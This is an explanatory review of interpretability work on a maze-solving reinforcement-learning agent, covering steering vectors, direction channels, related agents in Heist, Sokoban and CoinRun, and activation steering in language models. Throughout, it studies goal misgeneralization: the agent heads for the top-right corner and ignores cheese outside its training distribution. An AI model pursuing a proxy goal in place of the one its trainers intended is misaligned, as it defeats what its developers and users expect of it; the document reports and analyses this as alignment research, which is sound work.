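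Mini and colleagues instead suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the top-right corner and that the vector raises it. A reader commenting on Turner's post offered the simpler explanation that the vector changes what the network perceives, not what it values. Suppose the agent likes cheese and also prefers squares farther up and to the right. Adding the vector would make the extreme top-right corner appear reachable, so the agent would head there.

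The two ideas have different implications for subtraction. If the vector encodes the corner's priority, subtracting it should make the mouse less likely to go there. But subtraction had basically no impact in the examples from seeds 0 and 2, and it didn't lower the probability of the corner move across the 100 mazes. This favours the perceptual explanation, since an unaltered maze has no path to the extreme corner for the subtraction to remove. In the altered maze, subtracting the vector must cancel the effect of the alteration, at least from the starting square, because it restores the original activations there exactly.

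Another reader was less convinced. Later layers probably use any sign of a path to compute something like an attraction to the top right. If the vector already contained some of that attraction, subtracting it should have an effect whether or not the path exists. The disagreement is then about how much of this attraction the network has computed by this layer. One could compute the vector at later layers and test whether subtracting it starts to have an effect. That would suggest that the network has by then converted the evidence of a path into an attraction.

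### Larger coefficients

Turner also varied the coefficient α. These are his results for seed 0:

| Coefficient | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor changes |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | Goes up instead of down in the right-most column |
| 10 | Mostly unchanged, but more likely to go up in the right-most column |
| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left at each square |

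Between 0.5 and 1, a larger coefficient produces a larger effect. Above 1, the strength of the pull no longer grows in step with the coefficient, and eventually the policy breaks down. Turner is inconsistent about where this happens. He warns that the probabilities "crumble into garbage" in the pictures for 10 and 20, but later asks why he can add ten times the vector and still get roughly reasonable behaviour. His description of the picture for 10 fits the second remark better, so the breakdown in this maze probably occurs between 10 and 20. There is no reason to expect the same threshold elsewhere.

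The breakdown isn't surprising, because a coefficient of 1 often reproduces activations that a real maze could produce, but no maze contains ten or twenty openings on top of each other. It is harder to explain why the policy still works with a coefficient of 5, which suggests that the later layers can handle somewhat exaggerated activations. The ReLU steps, which set negative numbers to zero, could account for part of the uneven response. A reader proposed tracing how the output of the next few layers changes as α gradually increases from negative to positive. This might show why the vector works only when added, but the team hasn't reported trying it.

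### Transfer between mazes

The top-right vector from one maze often works in others. When Turner added seed 0's vector to the maze from seed 2, it sent the mouse to the corner. In seed 28, the same vector made the mouse go up and then right, but not quite into the corner. Adding seed 1's vector to the larger maze from seed 60 made the mouse navigate competently to the centre.

Turner wondered why the vector isn't specific to the maze where he computed it, since one would expect information about the corner to be mixed with information about the walls. The rule for cheese vectors suggests that the vector works for both seed 0 and seed 2 because the corners of their mazes are in the same place in the image. Both mazes are 13×13, and the padding puts mazes of the same size in the same part of the image, so the vector adds the signs of a path at about the right place.

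The strange result in seed 60 fits this too. The generator puts small mazes in the middle of the 25×25 grid, so the top-right corner of seed 1's 3×3 maze is close to the centre of the image. If the vector marks a location, it should draw the mouse in a large maze towards the middle. A general command to go up and to the right would have sent the mouse to the corner of seed 60 as well. This is only one of three transfers, so it's only suggestive, but it's the most informative because the two explanations predict different destinations.

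### Using both vectors at once

Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector in the same forward pass combines their effects, and the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. Turner calls the effects "roughly additive". Mini and colleagues were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere destructively, and in their appendix heading they claim only that this is *sometimes* the case. They illustrate the combination with vector fields but give no measurements of it.

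Each vector is zero outside the area that its change to the maze can influence, and the two areas hardly overlap when the cheese is far from the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector then gives nearly the same activations as a maze with a path to the corner and no cheese. The network can process such a maze well, so the mouse's coherent behaviour is to be expected. Placing the cheese close to the corner would be a harder test, because the two vectors would change many of the same activations and might interfere.

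Even if the activations combine cleanly, the changes in the mouse's moves need not add up. A reader of Turner's post wrote the claim as an equation. If D(s, t) is the change in the output after adding s times the cheese vector and t times the top-right vector, additivity means that:

D(s, t) = D(s, 0) + D(0, t)

So far, the evidence for this covers only negative s and positive t, where neither is large. Turner still saw the combination as encouraging for similar edits in language models.

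### A corner direction without corner channels

The top-right vector shows that one fixed change to this layer's activations can make the mouse more likely to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues have not identified channels in this layer that mark the corner the way the eleven cheese channels mark the cheese. The vector covers all 128 channels, and they don't report which ones produce its effect. They could find out by adding the vector to only some of the channels at a time.

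The network may have no channels that track the top-right corner. The cheese moves from maze to maze, so the network has to pass its position on to the later layers. The top right of the image is always in the same place, and the fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so they could favour open squares near the top right without any earlier channel marking the corner as a destination. Channels that respond to walls and corridors would be enough, and the top-right vector would work by changing their activations at a few squares. The bias toward the corner would then arise mostly in later layers, and signals that point along the path to it do appear close to the output.

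## Direction signals in the last convolutional layer

Seven more convolutional layers follow the point where the cheese channels appear, and two fully connected layers then turn the activations into a move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a forum post from July 2023, describes a search for the corner bias late in the network. Its author wanted to know why the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The work was a final project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research, and used software released by Mini and colleagues.

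### Two mazes that differ by one wall

The author built two mazes that differ only in the position of one wall. The way to the cheese is up in one maze and right in the other. If a part of the network has the same activations in both, it can't encode which move leads to the cheese. A part whose activations differ a lot might encode this, or it might only respond to the wall. Some activations vary more than others, so the author suggests comparing each difference with that activation's usual variation across random mazes.

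Channel 121 of the last convolutional layer showed the strongest effect. A ReLU step has already set any negative values there to zero, so the author simply added up the channel's activations to get one number per maze. Rotating the pair gave eight mazes, two for each direction. These are the sums for channel 121 and for channel 21, which also stood out:

| Way to the cheese | Channel 121 | Channel 21 |
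|---|---|---|
| Up | 36.7 and 35.3 | 0.0 and 0.6 |
| Right | 1.9 and 10.4 | 0.8 and 0.0 |
| Down | 6.1 and 1.4 | 34.5 and 28.3 |
| Left | 1.7 and 2.4 | 22.8 and 32.1 |

Channel 121 is high only when the way to the cheese is up, and channel 21 is high only when it is down or left. These directions assume that each rotation is a quarter turn clockwise, which fits the author's interpretation of both channels.

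Channel 121 has high values around the mouse, while the cheese channels have high values at the cheese's location. Any activation in the last layer can depend on any pixel, so one next to the mouse can respond to cheese on the far side of the maze. The analysis uses only the sums, on the assumption that the location of the high values doesn't matter. That makes the results easy to read, but the next layer has a separate weight for each position in the grid and may not respond to the sum itself.

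Channels 121 and 21 come first in the author's list of the ten channels with the largest effects. Seven of the ten favour a single direction: 71 and 121 favour up, 73 favours right, 17 and 123 favour down, and 80 and 112 favour left. The other three favour two directions each: channel 7 up or right, channel 21 down or left, and channel 35 up or left. This channel 7 is unrelated to the cheese channel of the same number, which is in an earlier layer. The author inferred these labels from the eight rotated mazes and checked only 121 and 73 on random mazes, so the labels for the other eight channels are tentative.

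### Following the signal to the corner

The author then tested channel 121 on 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 out-of-distribution random 25×25 mazes, with the mouse on a random square from which it could move up. In both sets, high sums tended to mean that the way to the cheese was up, but much more reliably in distribution. When the sum was above 30 in those mazes, the way to the cheese was almost certainly up.

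Next, the author took decision squares where the sum was above 30 and checked whether the policy's most likely move was up. The same test for channel 73 used moves to the right. The figures are percentages of the mazes in each row:

| Channel and cheese position | Follows signal, towards cheese | Follows signal, towards corner | Ignores signal towards cheese | Ignores signal towards corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
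| 121 (up), in distribution | 99.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 121 (up), out of distribution | 34.7 | 60.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 73 (right), in distribution | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 73 (right), out of distribution | 33 | 65 | 0 | 2 |

When channel 121 is high out of distribution, the mouse still goes up about 95 per cent of the time, but usually away from the cheese. With channel 73, it goes right 98 per cent of the time, and moves towards the corner account for 65 of those 98 percentage points. The results for the two channels were so similar that the author triple-checked for an accidentally repeated calculation.

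The author thinks the fully connected layers treat a high sum in channel 121 as a sign that the way to the cheese is up. This works almost perfectly when the cheese is in the top-right region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the channel often points along the route to the top-right corner, and the fully connected layers still respond to it the same way.

A high sum indicates more than an open square above the mouse. In the decision-square mazes for channel 121, up always led to either the cheese or the corner. Trim and Grayston also found that the direction favoured by a maze agent from the same project depends on the maze. In a maze without cheese, the agent went up with a probability of more than 80 per cent. In a second maze, where it could go up or step left towards the corner, it went left with a probability of 96 per cent. Two mazes are limited evidence, but they suggest that the agent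 responds to the route and doesn't just move up by habit.

The mazes in the table are unusual, however. All are the largest size, and the author kept only squares where channel 121 strongly favours up. Out of distribution, the mouse's most likely move leads towards the cheese in only about 35 per cent of the channel 121 cases, although Mini and colleagues found it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of their runs. A route to the top-right corner must also go up overall, while a route to randomly placed cheese often doesn't. Up would therefore lead to the corner more often than to the cheese even if the author had picked decision squares at random. There are no figures for decision squares with a low sum, so it's unclear how much of the 60.4 per cent comes from this.

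In distribution, the decision square is on average closer to both the cheese and the corner. The author didn't control for this, and so advises readers to discount the contrast between the two sets. The author also found that both channels point to the cheese less often when it is farther from the corner, which matches the behavioural statistics.

### Removing the signal to go up

To test whether channel 121 affects the mouse's moves, the author put the cheese in the extreme bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes. Up is rarely the right move in this set-up, so removing a signal to go up should help the mouse. These mazes were 15×15, because the mouse almost never finds cheese in that corner of a 25×25 maze. The author compared full runs of the original policy with runs in which channel 121 was zero throughout:

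| | Original found cheese | Original missed cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed policy found cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Zeroed policy missed cheese | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The success rate rises from about 40 to 52 per cent. The four figures add up to only 98 per cent, with no explanation for the missing 2 per cent. This gap can't account for the improvement, because even if the original policy succeeded and the zeroed policy failed in all the missing mazes, the rates would still be about 42 and 52 per cent.

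Some mazes would change from success to failure or back without any edit, because the mouse's moves are partly random. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and here the gains outnumber the losses by more than four to one. Zero is a fairly normal value for this channel, which often stays near zero in unedited runs, so this edit is gentler than setting channel 55 to zero.

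This is good evidence that channel 121 influences the route, but weaker evidence for the label "go up", because the test measured how often the mouse found the cheese, not how often it moved up. Any edit that weakened the pull towards the top right would probably help a mouse whose cheese is at the bottom right, and there is no comparison with another channel set to zero. One could repeat the test with the cheese in the top-left corner, where losing a signal to go up should make the mouse worse at finding it. Raising channel 121 at squares where the mouse normally goes right would test the label even more directly.

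The policy with channel 121 zeroed also missed the cheese in more than 40 per cent of the mazes, so that channel can't be the only source of the bias.

### Votes for a move

The author proposes that the network contains many components like channel 121, each of which responds to different inputs and pushes for a particular move. Some push towards the cheese and others towards the corner. The last layers combine the pushes, and the mouse takes the move with the stronger total. In its simplest form, the total for a move m would be:

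push(m) = Σ_c w(c, m) × s_c

Here s_c is the sum of channel c, and w(c, m) is how strongly that channel favours the move. (The real calculation is more complicated, because there is a ReLU step between the fully connected layers.)

Suppose that up leads to the corner and right leads to the cheese. Two channels add 5 and 2 to the signal for up, and two others add 4 and 2 to the signal for right. Up is stronger, 7 to 6, so the mouse heads for the corner. Setting the strongest channel to zero reduces the signal for up to 2, so the mouse turns towards the cheese. If the other channel for up had a strength of 7 instead of 2, up would still be stronger after the edit, 7 to 6. This would explain why zeroing channel 121 changes the outcome in some mazes and not in others.

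In the table of decision squares, channel 73 points to the corner in 2 per cent of in-distribution cases, and the mouse never follows it. Out of distribution, it points to the corner in 67 per cent of cases, and the mouse nearly always follows. This difference is further evidence that the fully connected layers also use other information, perhaps from channels that respond strongly to cheese near the corner.

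The author also set 16 channels to zero together, choosing those that seemed most important for the original pair of mazes. The vector field changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese instead of the corner. This shows that the 16 channels don't control the choice on their own, at least in that maze. It is only weak evidence against the voting hypothesis, because removing votes on both sides can leave the same side ahead. The author also considers the test poor because some important channels never come close to zero. Channel 7, for instance, ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they never normally receive.

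Networks can also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one layer of attention heads (the parts that move information between words) from a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. The maze network has little after its last convolutional layer that could compensate in this way. If something made up for the 16 missing channels, it was more likely the remaining channels in the same layer.

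A reader commented that the hypothesis is basically the picture in shard theory, where several motivations contribute to each decision. The author agreed that the theory fits well. But the fit isn't very informative, because the last layers of almost any neural network combine many signals, even in networks that nobody would describe as having several motivations.

The author's "wild guess" is that some components point to the corner because the mouse first learned to go there and then gradually learned to go to the cheese instead. Once it succeeded on every training maze, nothing would have pushed it to unlearn what remained of the old habit. Copies of the network saved at different points in training could be used to test this. If the guess is right, channels 121 and 73 should point to the corner more consistently in the early copies.

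### From a place to a direction

Halfway through the network, channel 55 marks where the cheese is, even in places where it never lay during training. At the end of the convolutional layers, channel 121 favours a move, and out of distribution that move often leads to the corner. The network therefore probably misgeneralizes because the layers in between give the cheese's position too little weight when computing a direction, rather than because it fails to detect the cheese. Recording the cheese and direction channels in the same mazes would show whether channel 55 still marks the cheese clearly when channel 121 points to the corner, but neither team did this.

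Mini and colleagues call the cheese channels part of a "motivational API", an interface that passes the cheese's location to later circuits. The direction channels may be part of what those circuits produce, but nobody has traced the steps from the cheese channels to the direction channels.

The network may use a flood fill, which spreads a label from square to square along the open corridors. Trim and Grayston saw what might be the start of one near the beginning of the network, where a signal for "mouse goes right" seemed to run along one path and a signal for "mouse goes up" along another, though they caution that the patterns are fuzzy. A flood fill that advances one grid position per layer would cover only about 20 squares in the layers after the cheese channels, and routes in a large maze can be several times longer. For those routes, the network would have to join shorter stretches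 or rely on shortcuts.

The mazes' regular layout may make shortcuts easier to learn. The July 2023 post points out that squares with two even coordinates are always open and squares with two odd coordinates are always walls. Junctions can therefore occur only on the even squares, and on each square between them the mouse can move only vertically or only horizontally. The post also asks whether a network trained on less regular mazes would develop a clear "go up" channel at all.

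Experimenters could use the edits at the earlier layer to study the missing steps. They could mark a spot in channel 55 and measure whether the direction channels switch to the route that leads there. Adding Turner's top-right vector should raise channels 121 and 73 wherever up or right leads to the corner. If the mouse changed course but the direction channels didn't respond, the edits would have to work through other channels in the last layer.

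## The same methods in other agents and in language models

Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels in one network and made nearly all their edits in that network. Langosco and colleagues had trained 14 other maze agents, with the cheese placed in regions of different sizes, so Turner could check whether the cheese vector also works in them. He had avoided looking at those agents' results so that he could write down a prediction first.

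### The cheese vector in the sibling networks

Turner gave an 80 per cent probability that subtracting the cheese vector would "visibly, obviously work" in at least 7 of the 14. He meant roughly that, in a maze where the agent normally goes to the cheese, the edit would leave far fewer arrows pointing towards it.

Turner was too pessimistic. He could load almost any of the other networks and rerun the same analysis, and nearly all his comments on the 5×5 network still applied. The doubtful cases are the networks with the two smallest regions. The 1×1 network never goes out of its way for cheese, so the vector has nothing to remove and the method works only trivially. The 2×2 network rarely goes for cheese, and in the maze Turner shows for it, the edit changes the arrow on a single square next to the cheese. Even without these two, 12 networks remain, well above the seven he needed.

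The person who made the forecast judged the outcome himself, by eye, and illustrates it with one maze for each of a few networks. There is no number for the sibling networks comparable to the drop from 0.81 to 0.03 in the 5×5 network.

The success is also less surprising than odds of 80 per cent suggest. All 15 networks have the same layers, so whatever each one learned in training, the subtraction exactly cancels the effect of distant cheese, as it does in the 5×5 network. The method should therefore work in any sibling whose moves depend on the cheese, at least in large mazes.

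The result was less clean in the 14×14 network, where the edited agent weakly avoided the cheese. Turner suggests that a smaller coefficient might work better. But if subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the network, subtracting all of it should be about right, and subtracting less would leave part of the signal. The arrows pointing away from the cheese may just show how this network behaves without cheese in the maze. Turner could check by deleting the cheese and comparing the resulting vector field with the edited agent's.

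This test covered only the vector. It doesn't show whether the siblings have cheese channels, or whether changing one activation would redirect them.

### Which pixels matter

Trim and Grayston used *saliency maps*, which colour each part of the input image by how much it influences the network's output. They put the cheese at the bottom left of a maze, and the map highlighted the mouse and a broad area at the top right, but only faintly highlighted the cheese. The agent's probability of moving right was 69 per cent.

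In another maze, the agent also set off away from the cheese and towards the top-right corner. Trim and Grayston wondered whether the agent goes to the corner first and then turns to the cheese, so they placed it in the corner. Its probability of moving down was about 51 per cent, and its probability of moving left, towards the cheese, was less than 10 per cent. In that maze, at least, reaching the corner didn't make the agent turn to the cheese.

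The maps are harder to interpret. Trim and Grayston describe the response near the cheese in the second maze as high in one sentence and minimal in another. A strong response also wouldn't show whether the cheese makes the move towards it more or less likely.

### An agent with several targets

The maze agent has only one kind of object to collect. A master's student at the University of Cape Town studied how a network pursues several in turn, using another Procgen game called Heist. The agent collects up to three keys, which open locks of the same colour, and then reaches a gem. The order in training is always blue, green, red, gem. The student used a smaller network, with five convolutional layers instead of 15, and trained it with PPO on an unlimited supply of levels for about 800 million steps. The network learned to complete nearly all levels.

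The first experiment used a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. The agent walked a single route, and at every step the student ran the network on four versions of the image, each with a different object in the same place. The student then averaged each channel's activations over the whole grid. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels, so the blue key and the gem did not have separate channels.

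Along the route, the averages for the four objects rose and fell together, with mean correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the later layers. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the four images share the same walls and mouse position, so the averages would probably move together anyway. The steady gap between the averages is more informative, because it depends on the object.

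If the level of activation tells later layers which object to pursue, then shifting the level should change the agent's choice. The student built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm, and added the same number to every activation in a layer. These are some of the results:

| Layer | Number added | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
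| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |

The agent could still navigate the maze, but at the most extreme settings it more often collected nothing. According to the student, vectors like those of Mini and colleagues were far less effective in this agent.

Many activations are strongly negative at the start of a level, and the averages jump upwards each time the agent collects something. The student's explanation is that adding a positive number imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This accounts for the green key, but not for the red one, which the agent chooses after a negative shift in one layer and a positive shift in another. The student concedes this, and also that it is hard to predict which number will produce which choice. The highest percentages come from trying many numbers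 and picking the best, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

The negative activations follow the layout of the maze and cover the areas the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. A second edit gives stronger evidence. The student set the activations to zero in three of the four arms of the cross maze, without changing the walls. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, even when that meant taking the green key before the blue one. It avoided the zeroed arms whatever objects they contained, so the edit acts on places rather than on kinds of object. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

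Zero is a value these activations normally take, so this edit avoids the main objection to setting channel 55 to nine times its usual strength. In the Heist network, the negative activations carry the signal. This is a reason to be careful with the negative activations in the maze network, which Mini and colleagues suspected were mostly noise.

### Are the channels really shared?

A channel that responds to four objects might be mixing four separate signals. *Sparse autoencoders*, a common tool for separating such mixtures, are small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of components. Only a few components are active at once, and researchers hope that each will have a single meaning. The student trained five sparse autoencoders on each of two layers. The components behaved much like the original channels, in that a single component could draw the agent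 to several objects, depending on how strongly the student activated it.

The autoencoders preserved nearly all of the agent's performance, so they kept the information that matters for playing. Most of the successful edits to components needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, and the student treats these edits as a probe of the network's structure rather than an imitation of normal behaviour. Separate components could also exist even if the search failed to find them.

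In the first layer, individual channels detect particular objects with over 90 per cent accuracy, including five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. The sharing therefore doesn't extend to the whole network, which seems to detect the objects separately at first and then combine the signals.

The student also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a layer's activations. They identified the current target with 96.6 to 99.3 per cent accuracy in the later convolutional layers, but only 76.8 per cent in the second fully connected layer. Accuracy for the direction of movement peaked in that layer, at 67.3 per cent. The order is similar in the maze network, where the cheese's location appears halfway through and direction signals appear near the end. However, accuracy for direction was already 63.6 per cent in one of the convolutional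 layers, so the two stages overlap a good deal.

The student concludes that networks may represent targets differently when they have several. That is plausible, but the networks also differ in size. The layer has 128 channels in the maze network and 32 in the Heist network, so the smaller network may share channels because it has fewer of them. Most of the results also come from a single saved copy of the network. The pattern of negative activations appears in copies from other points in training, but the roles of particular channels change. Training a full-size network on Heist would show whether the sharing comes from the game or from the network's size.

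### A network that stores its plan

Researchers have found channels in the maze network that track the cheese's location, but no record of a route. Taufeeque and colleagues did find a record of the route in the Sokoban network, in a paper that appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

Sokoban is a harder planning problem than a maze because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has a memory, and it runs its three main layers three times before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues classify 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*, which store the future movements of boxes or of the agent. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover later ones. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can store the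 second movement until the first is over.

Two of the smaller groups resemble channels in the maze network. Eight channels mostly mark objects, such as the targets for the boxes, much as the cheese channels mark the cheese. Another eight encode the next move. Four of these mark it at the agent's square, one for each direction, and the other four spread it over the whole grid for the final layers to use. Channel 121 of the maze network, which favours going up and is high around the mouse, would fit into this second group. Both networks seem to contain a map of objects and a signal for the next move, but only the Sokoban network is known to have path channels between the map and the signal.

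The maze network may have something similar in the layers that nobody has examined closely, or it may work without it. The network has no memory, so it can't carry a plan from one move to the next and only has to compute the next step each time.

To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored and let the network recompute those activations from a single observation. This removes the long-term plan but keeps the activations closer to normal than holding them at zero would. The share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. There are 59 path channels, so the larger drop could have come from erasing more channels. To check this, they repeated the test on 37 random path channels, and the share still dropped by 41.3 per cent.

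They then edited channels to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take, in a sample of 10,000 moves:

| Channels edited | Edits that produced the intended move |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the grid | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths only | 86.3% |
| Agent paths only | 53.2% |

The success rate for agent paths is low because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the sample includes moves where it is. The maze study has no true success rates like these. But each of these rates covers a single move, while an edit to channel 55 has to bring the mouse to a place that may be dozens of moves away.

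Taufeeque and colleagues also used knowledge of how the network builds its plans to make a different kind of edit. The filters that extend a path from square to square were trained on 10×10 boards. Multiplying these filters by 1.4 made the longer paths stable, and the agent solved a 40×40 level. Nobody understands the maze network's later layers well enough to make a comparable change.

The Sokoban network is less useful than the maze network for studying a change of goal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a forum post about a transformer-based agent, points out that retargeting is infeasible in Sokoban. An experimenter can make the agent push a box the wrong way, but the game has no equivalent of a second piece of cheese.

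Taufeeque and colleagues call their agent a mesa-optimizer because it plans internally and its path channels work somewhat like estimates of value. They add that these estimates differ from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, a penalty the path channels don't represent. The agent still tends to choose short routes, but only because a short path connects the box to its target sooner and then suppresses the competing paths. A preference can therefore come from how a plan forms, without any channel that represents it, and the same could be true of the mouse's preference for the corner.

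### Blinding an agent in CoinRun

Before the maze work, Hilton and colleagues edited a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They identified combinations of channels that respond to particular objects, then changed the network's weights by hand to make the agent blind to one kind of object at a time. In a test on 10,000 levels, blinding the agent to buzzsaws raised the share of levels it failed because of them from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent and left other failures almost unchanged. Blinding it to enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. It also raised failures caused by enemies moving right from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent, possibly because enemies can turn round.

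The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20 per cent of levels, and the edit produced about two-fifths of that effect. Repeating the procedure raised this to about half, but going further damaged other abilities. They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Mini and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about cheese after finding that real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than edits to all eleven cheese channels.

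Mini and colleagues record Turner's estimates of the probability that a simple difference vector would do at least as well as the buzzsaw edit. He started at 70 per cent, dropped to 40 when he realized that buzzsaws move around in the image, and went back up to 60 after further results. His worry about movement was reasonable, since a cheese vector usually stops working when the cheese is more than two squares from its original place. The team reports no test of his forecast.

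Hilton and colleagues also proposed a *diversity hypothesis*, that interpretable features tend to arise only where training is varied enough. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers rated eight features of each network. On average, the raters judged about 20 per cent of the features interpretable with 100 levels and about 84 per cent with 100,000. The raters could partly guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The maze siblings would be good for testing it because the cheese's position varied more in training for some than for others. If the hypothesis applies to cheese, clear cheese channels should be rare in the 1×1 network and easy to find in the 15×15 one.

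### Language models

Mini and colleagues proposed the *algebraic value-editing conjecture*, which holds that difference vectors could deeply change properties such as niceness in other models without retraining. In early 2023, Turner gave 60 per cent odds that such edits could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35 per cent on 4 March, after other vectors had failed in the maze agent, and raised it to 65 per cent five days later. He wrote that whether the edits would work reliably was "another question entirely".

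Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, tried the idea in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added five times the difference at an early layer. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you're a wonderful person". The team chose the best of three completions for its examples, and could not find a vector for speaking French in an hour of trying. A wedding vector improved the model's predictions of wedding-related sentences without worsening its predictions of unrelated ones. Turner later reported being more confident that the method preserves the model's other abilities.

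Later studies are less encouraging about how reliable steering is. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists less coherent text and weaker capabilities among the known side effects, and describes existing evaluations as fragmented.

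Joschka Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied difference vectors for 36 behaviours in one Llama 2 model. The vectors work on average, but their effect varies from prompt to prompt and is unreliable for many behaviours. Braun found them more reliable when the pairs of examples produce similar differences. Cheese vectors from mazes with the cheese in different places are probably not similar, since each changes a different part of the grid. That would explain why the team never found one vector that hides cheese everywhere.

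## Whether the network has a goal of reaching cheese

The edits show that the cheese channels affect where the mouse goes, but people can still disagree about what the channels are. "The network has a goal of reaching cheese" could mean only that something in the network pulls the mouse towards cheese in some mazes, or it could mean that the network stores an objective and works out moves to achieve it in any maze. The team and its readers mostly agree on the weaker claim but disagree about how much more the evidence supports.

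### Belief or motivation

Mini and colleagues present channel 55 as a piece of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". A reader asked why they don't treat it as the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that moving the cheese would most obviously change the agent's model of its location. A shopper who hears that the bakery has moved will walk to a different street, but she still wants bread. Editing channel 55 might similarly redirect the mouse by changing where it believes the cheese is, without changing its goal.

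One team member suggested in reply that each cheese channel is a "perceptual gate" to its own computation. This is compatible with the reader's view, because several later computations could use the same kind of record, each with its own conditions. The motivation would then be in those computations rather than in the channels.

Another reply defined "cheese-seeking motivation" as the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese, if there is any. Under this definition, changing the agent's motivation includes changing where it "thinks" the cheese is. The reply added that every motivation must reduce to simple operations that aren't motivations themselves, so anyone who looks at one of these operations alone will wonder where the motivation is.

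That is surely right about neural networks in general, but it doesn't show that this channel is more than a record of where the cheese is. The definition is also so broad that it would include the first filters that respond to yellow, since they too help attract the mouse to the cheese.

The reader accepted that motivations reduce to simpler parts, but argued that a capable planner might use a belief in so many ways that an experimenter who edits it can't predict the resulting behaviour. Changing where a robot believes the red balls are would alter its movements, but wouldn't reliably give it a new job, such as petting every cat in the building. The reader would use the word "values" only for parts that do give an experimenter this kind of control. The team member agreed that editing beliefs wouldn't provide that control, and said the project's main attraction was learning how training shapes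 motivations.

The network's design somewhat supports the belief reading. When the cheese is more than about eight squares from the corner, the activations around the cheese can't directly encode that distance, because each depends on only a patch of the image, though the edge of the image might provide an indirect clue. Yet that distance is the best predictor of whether the mouse gets the cheese. Later layers therefore probably do most of the weighing of cheese against corner, using activations that mark the cheese but carry little information about whether the mouse will pursue it.

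The team could check this in the existing network by comparing channel 55 in mazes where the mouse pursues the cheese and mazes where it ignores it. If the mark were equally strong in both, it would look like a record of the cheese's location. A second test could use the network's other output, its estimate of the reward still to come. A belief that there is cheese next to the mouse should raise this estimate as well as change the next move. If an artificial mark in channel 55 changed the moves but not the estimate, it would look more like a push towards a place than a belief about cheese.

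These tests can't fully separate the two readings, because reaching the cheese always earned a reward in training, so the network never had to locate cheese and then avoid it. A cleaner experiment would train a new network on mazes where cheese earns a reward if the walls are green and a penalty if they are grey. Some other object would earn a reward in both kinds of maze.

Suppose a channel marks the cheese equally in green and grey mazes, but an artificial mark in that channel attracts the mouse in green mazes and repels it in grey ones. The channel would then record where the cheese is, and later layers would determine how the mouse responds. A channel that marks the cheese only in green mazes, or where an artificial mark attracts the mouse in both, would be closer to a motivation. The eleven cheese channels might well be a mixture of the two kinds.

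### What the 5×5 region rewards

In a comment under the post by Mini and colleagues, Turner argues that the 5×5 network contradicts a common view of training, in which the policy that earns the most reward wins and inductive bias only breaks ties. He accepts that training with a 1×1 region can't distinguish a corner-seeker from a cheese-seeker. But with a 5×5 region, a mouse can reach the top-right region without finding the cheese, so the goal "go to the top right" doesn't maximize reward in training. The trained mouse still often heads there and walks past cheese.

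Turner concludes that the network learned several goals that become stronger in different situations, and that some of them wouldn't maximize reward if the mouse pursued them alone. On this view, the network didn't pick the wrong goal from a set of equally rewarding ones.

The step from the mouse's behaviour to this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The mouse ignores cheese in mazes where the cheese is outside the training region, and training reward doesn't depend on what a policy does there. It helps to compare whole policies:

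| Policy | Reward in training | Finds cheese placed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to the cheese | Full | Always |
| Go to the extreme corner and stay there | Often none | Only if it is on the way |
| Go towards the top right and turn to the cheese when it is close | Nearly full | Sometimes |

The 5×5 network behaves roughly like the last of these. When Ulisse Mini retrained it, average reward levelled off at the maximum, so the policy must lose little reward in training. Someone who believes that reward comes first can therefore say that training found a policy with nearly full reward, and that inductive bias determined what it does outside training. To refute this, Turner would have to show that the network earns clearly less reward in training than a pure cheese-seeker would.

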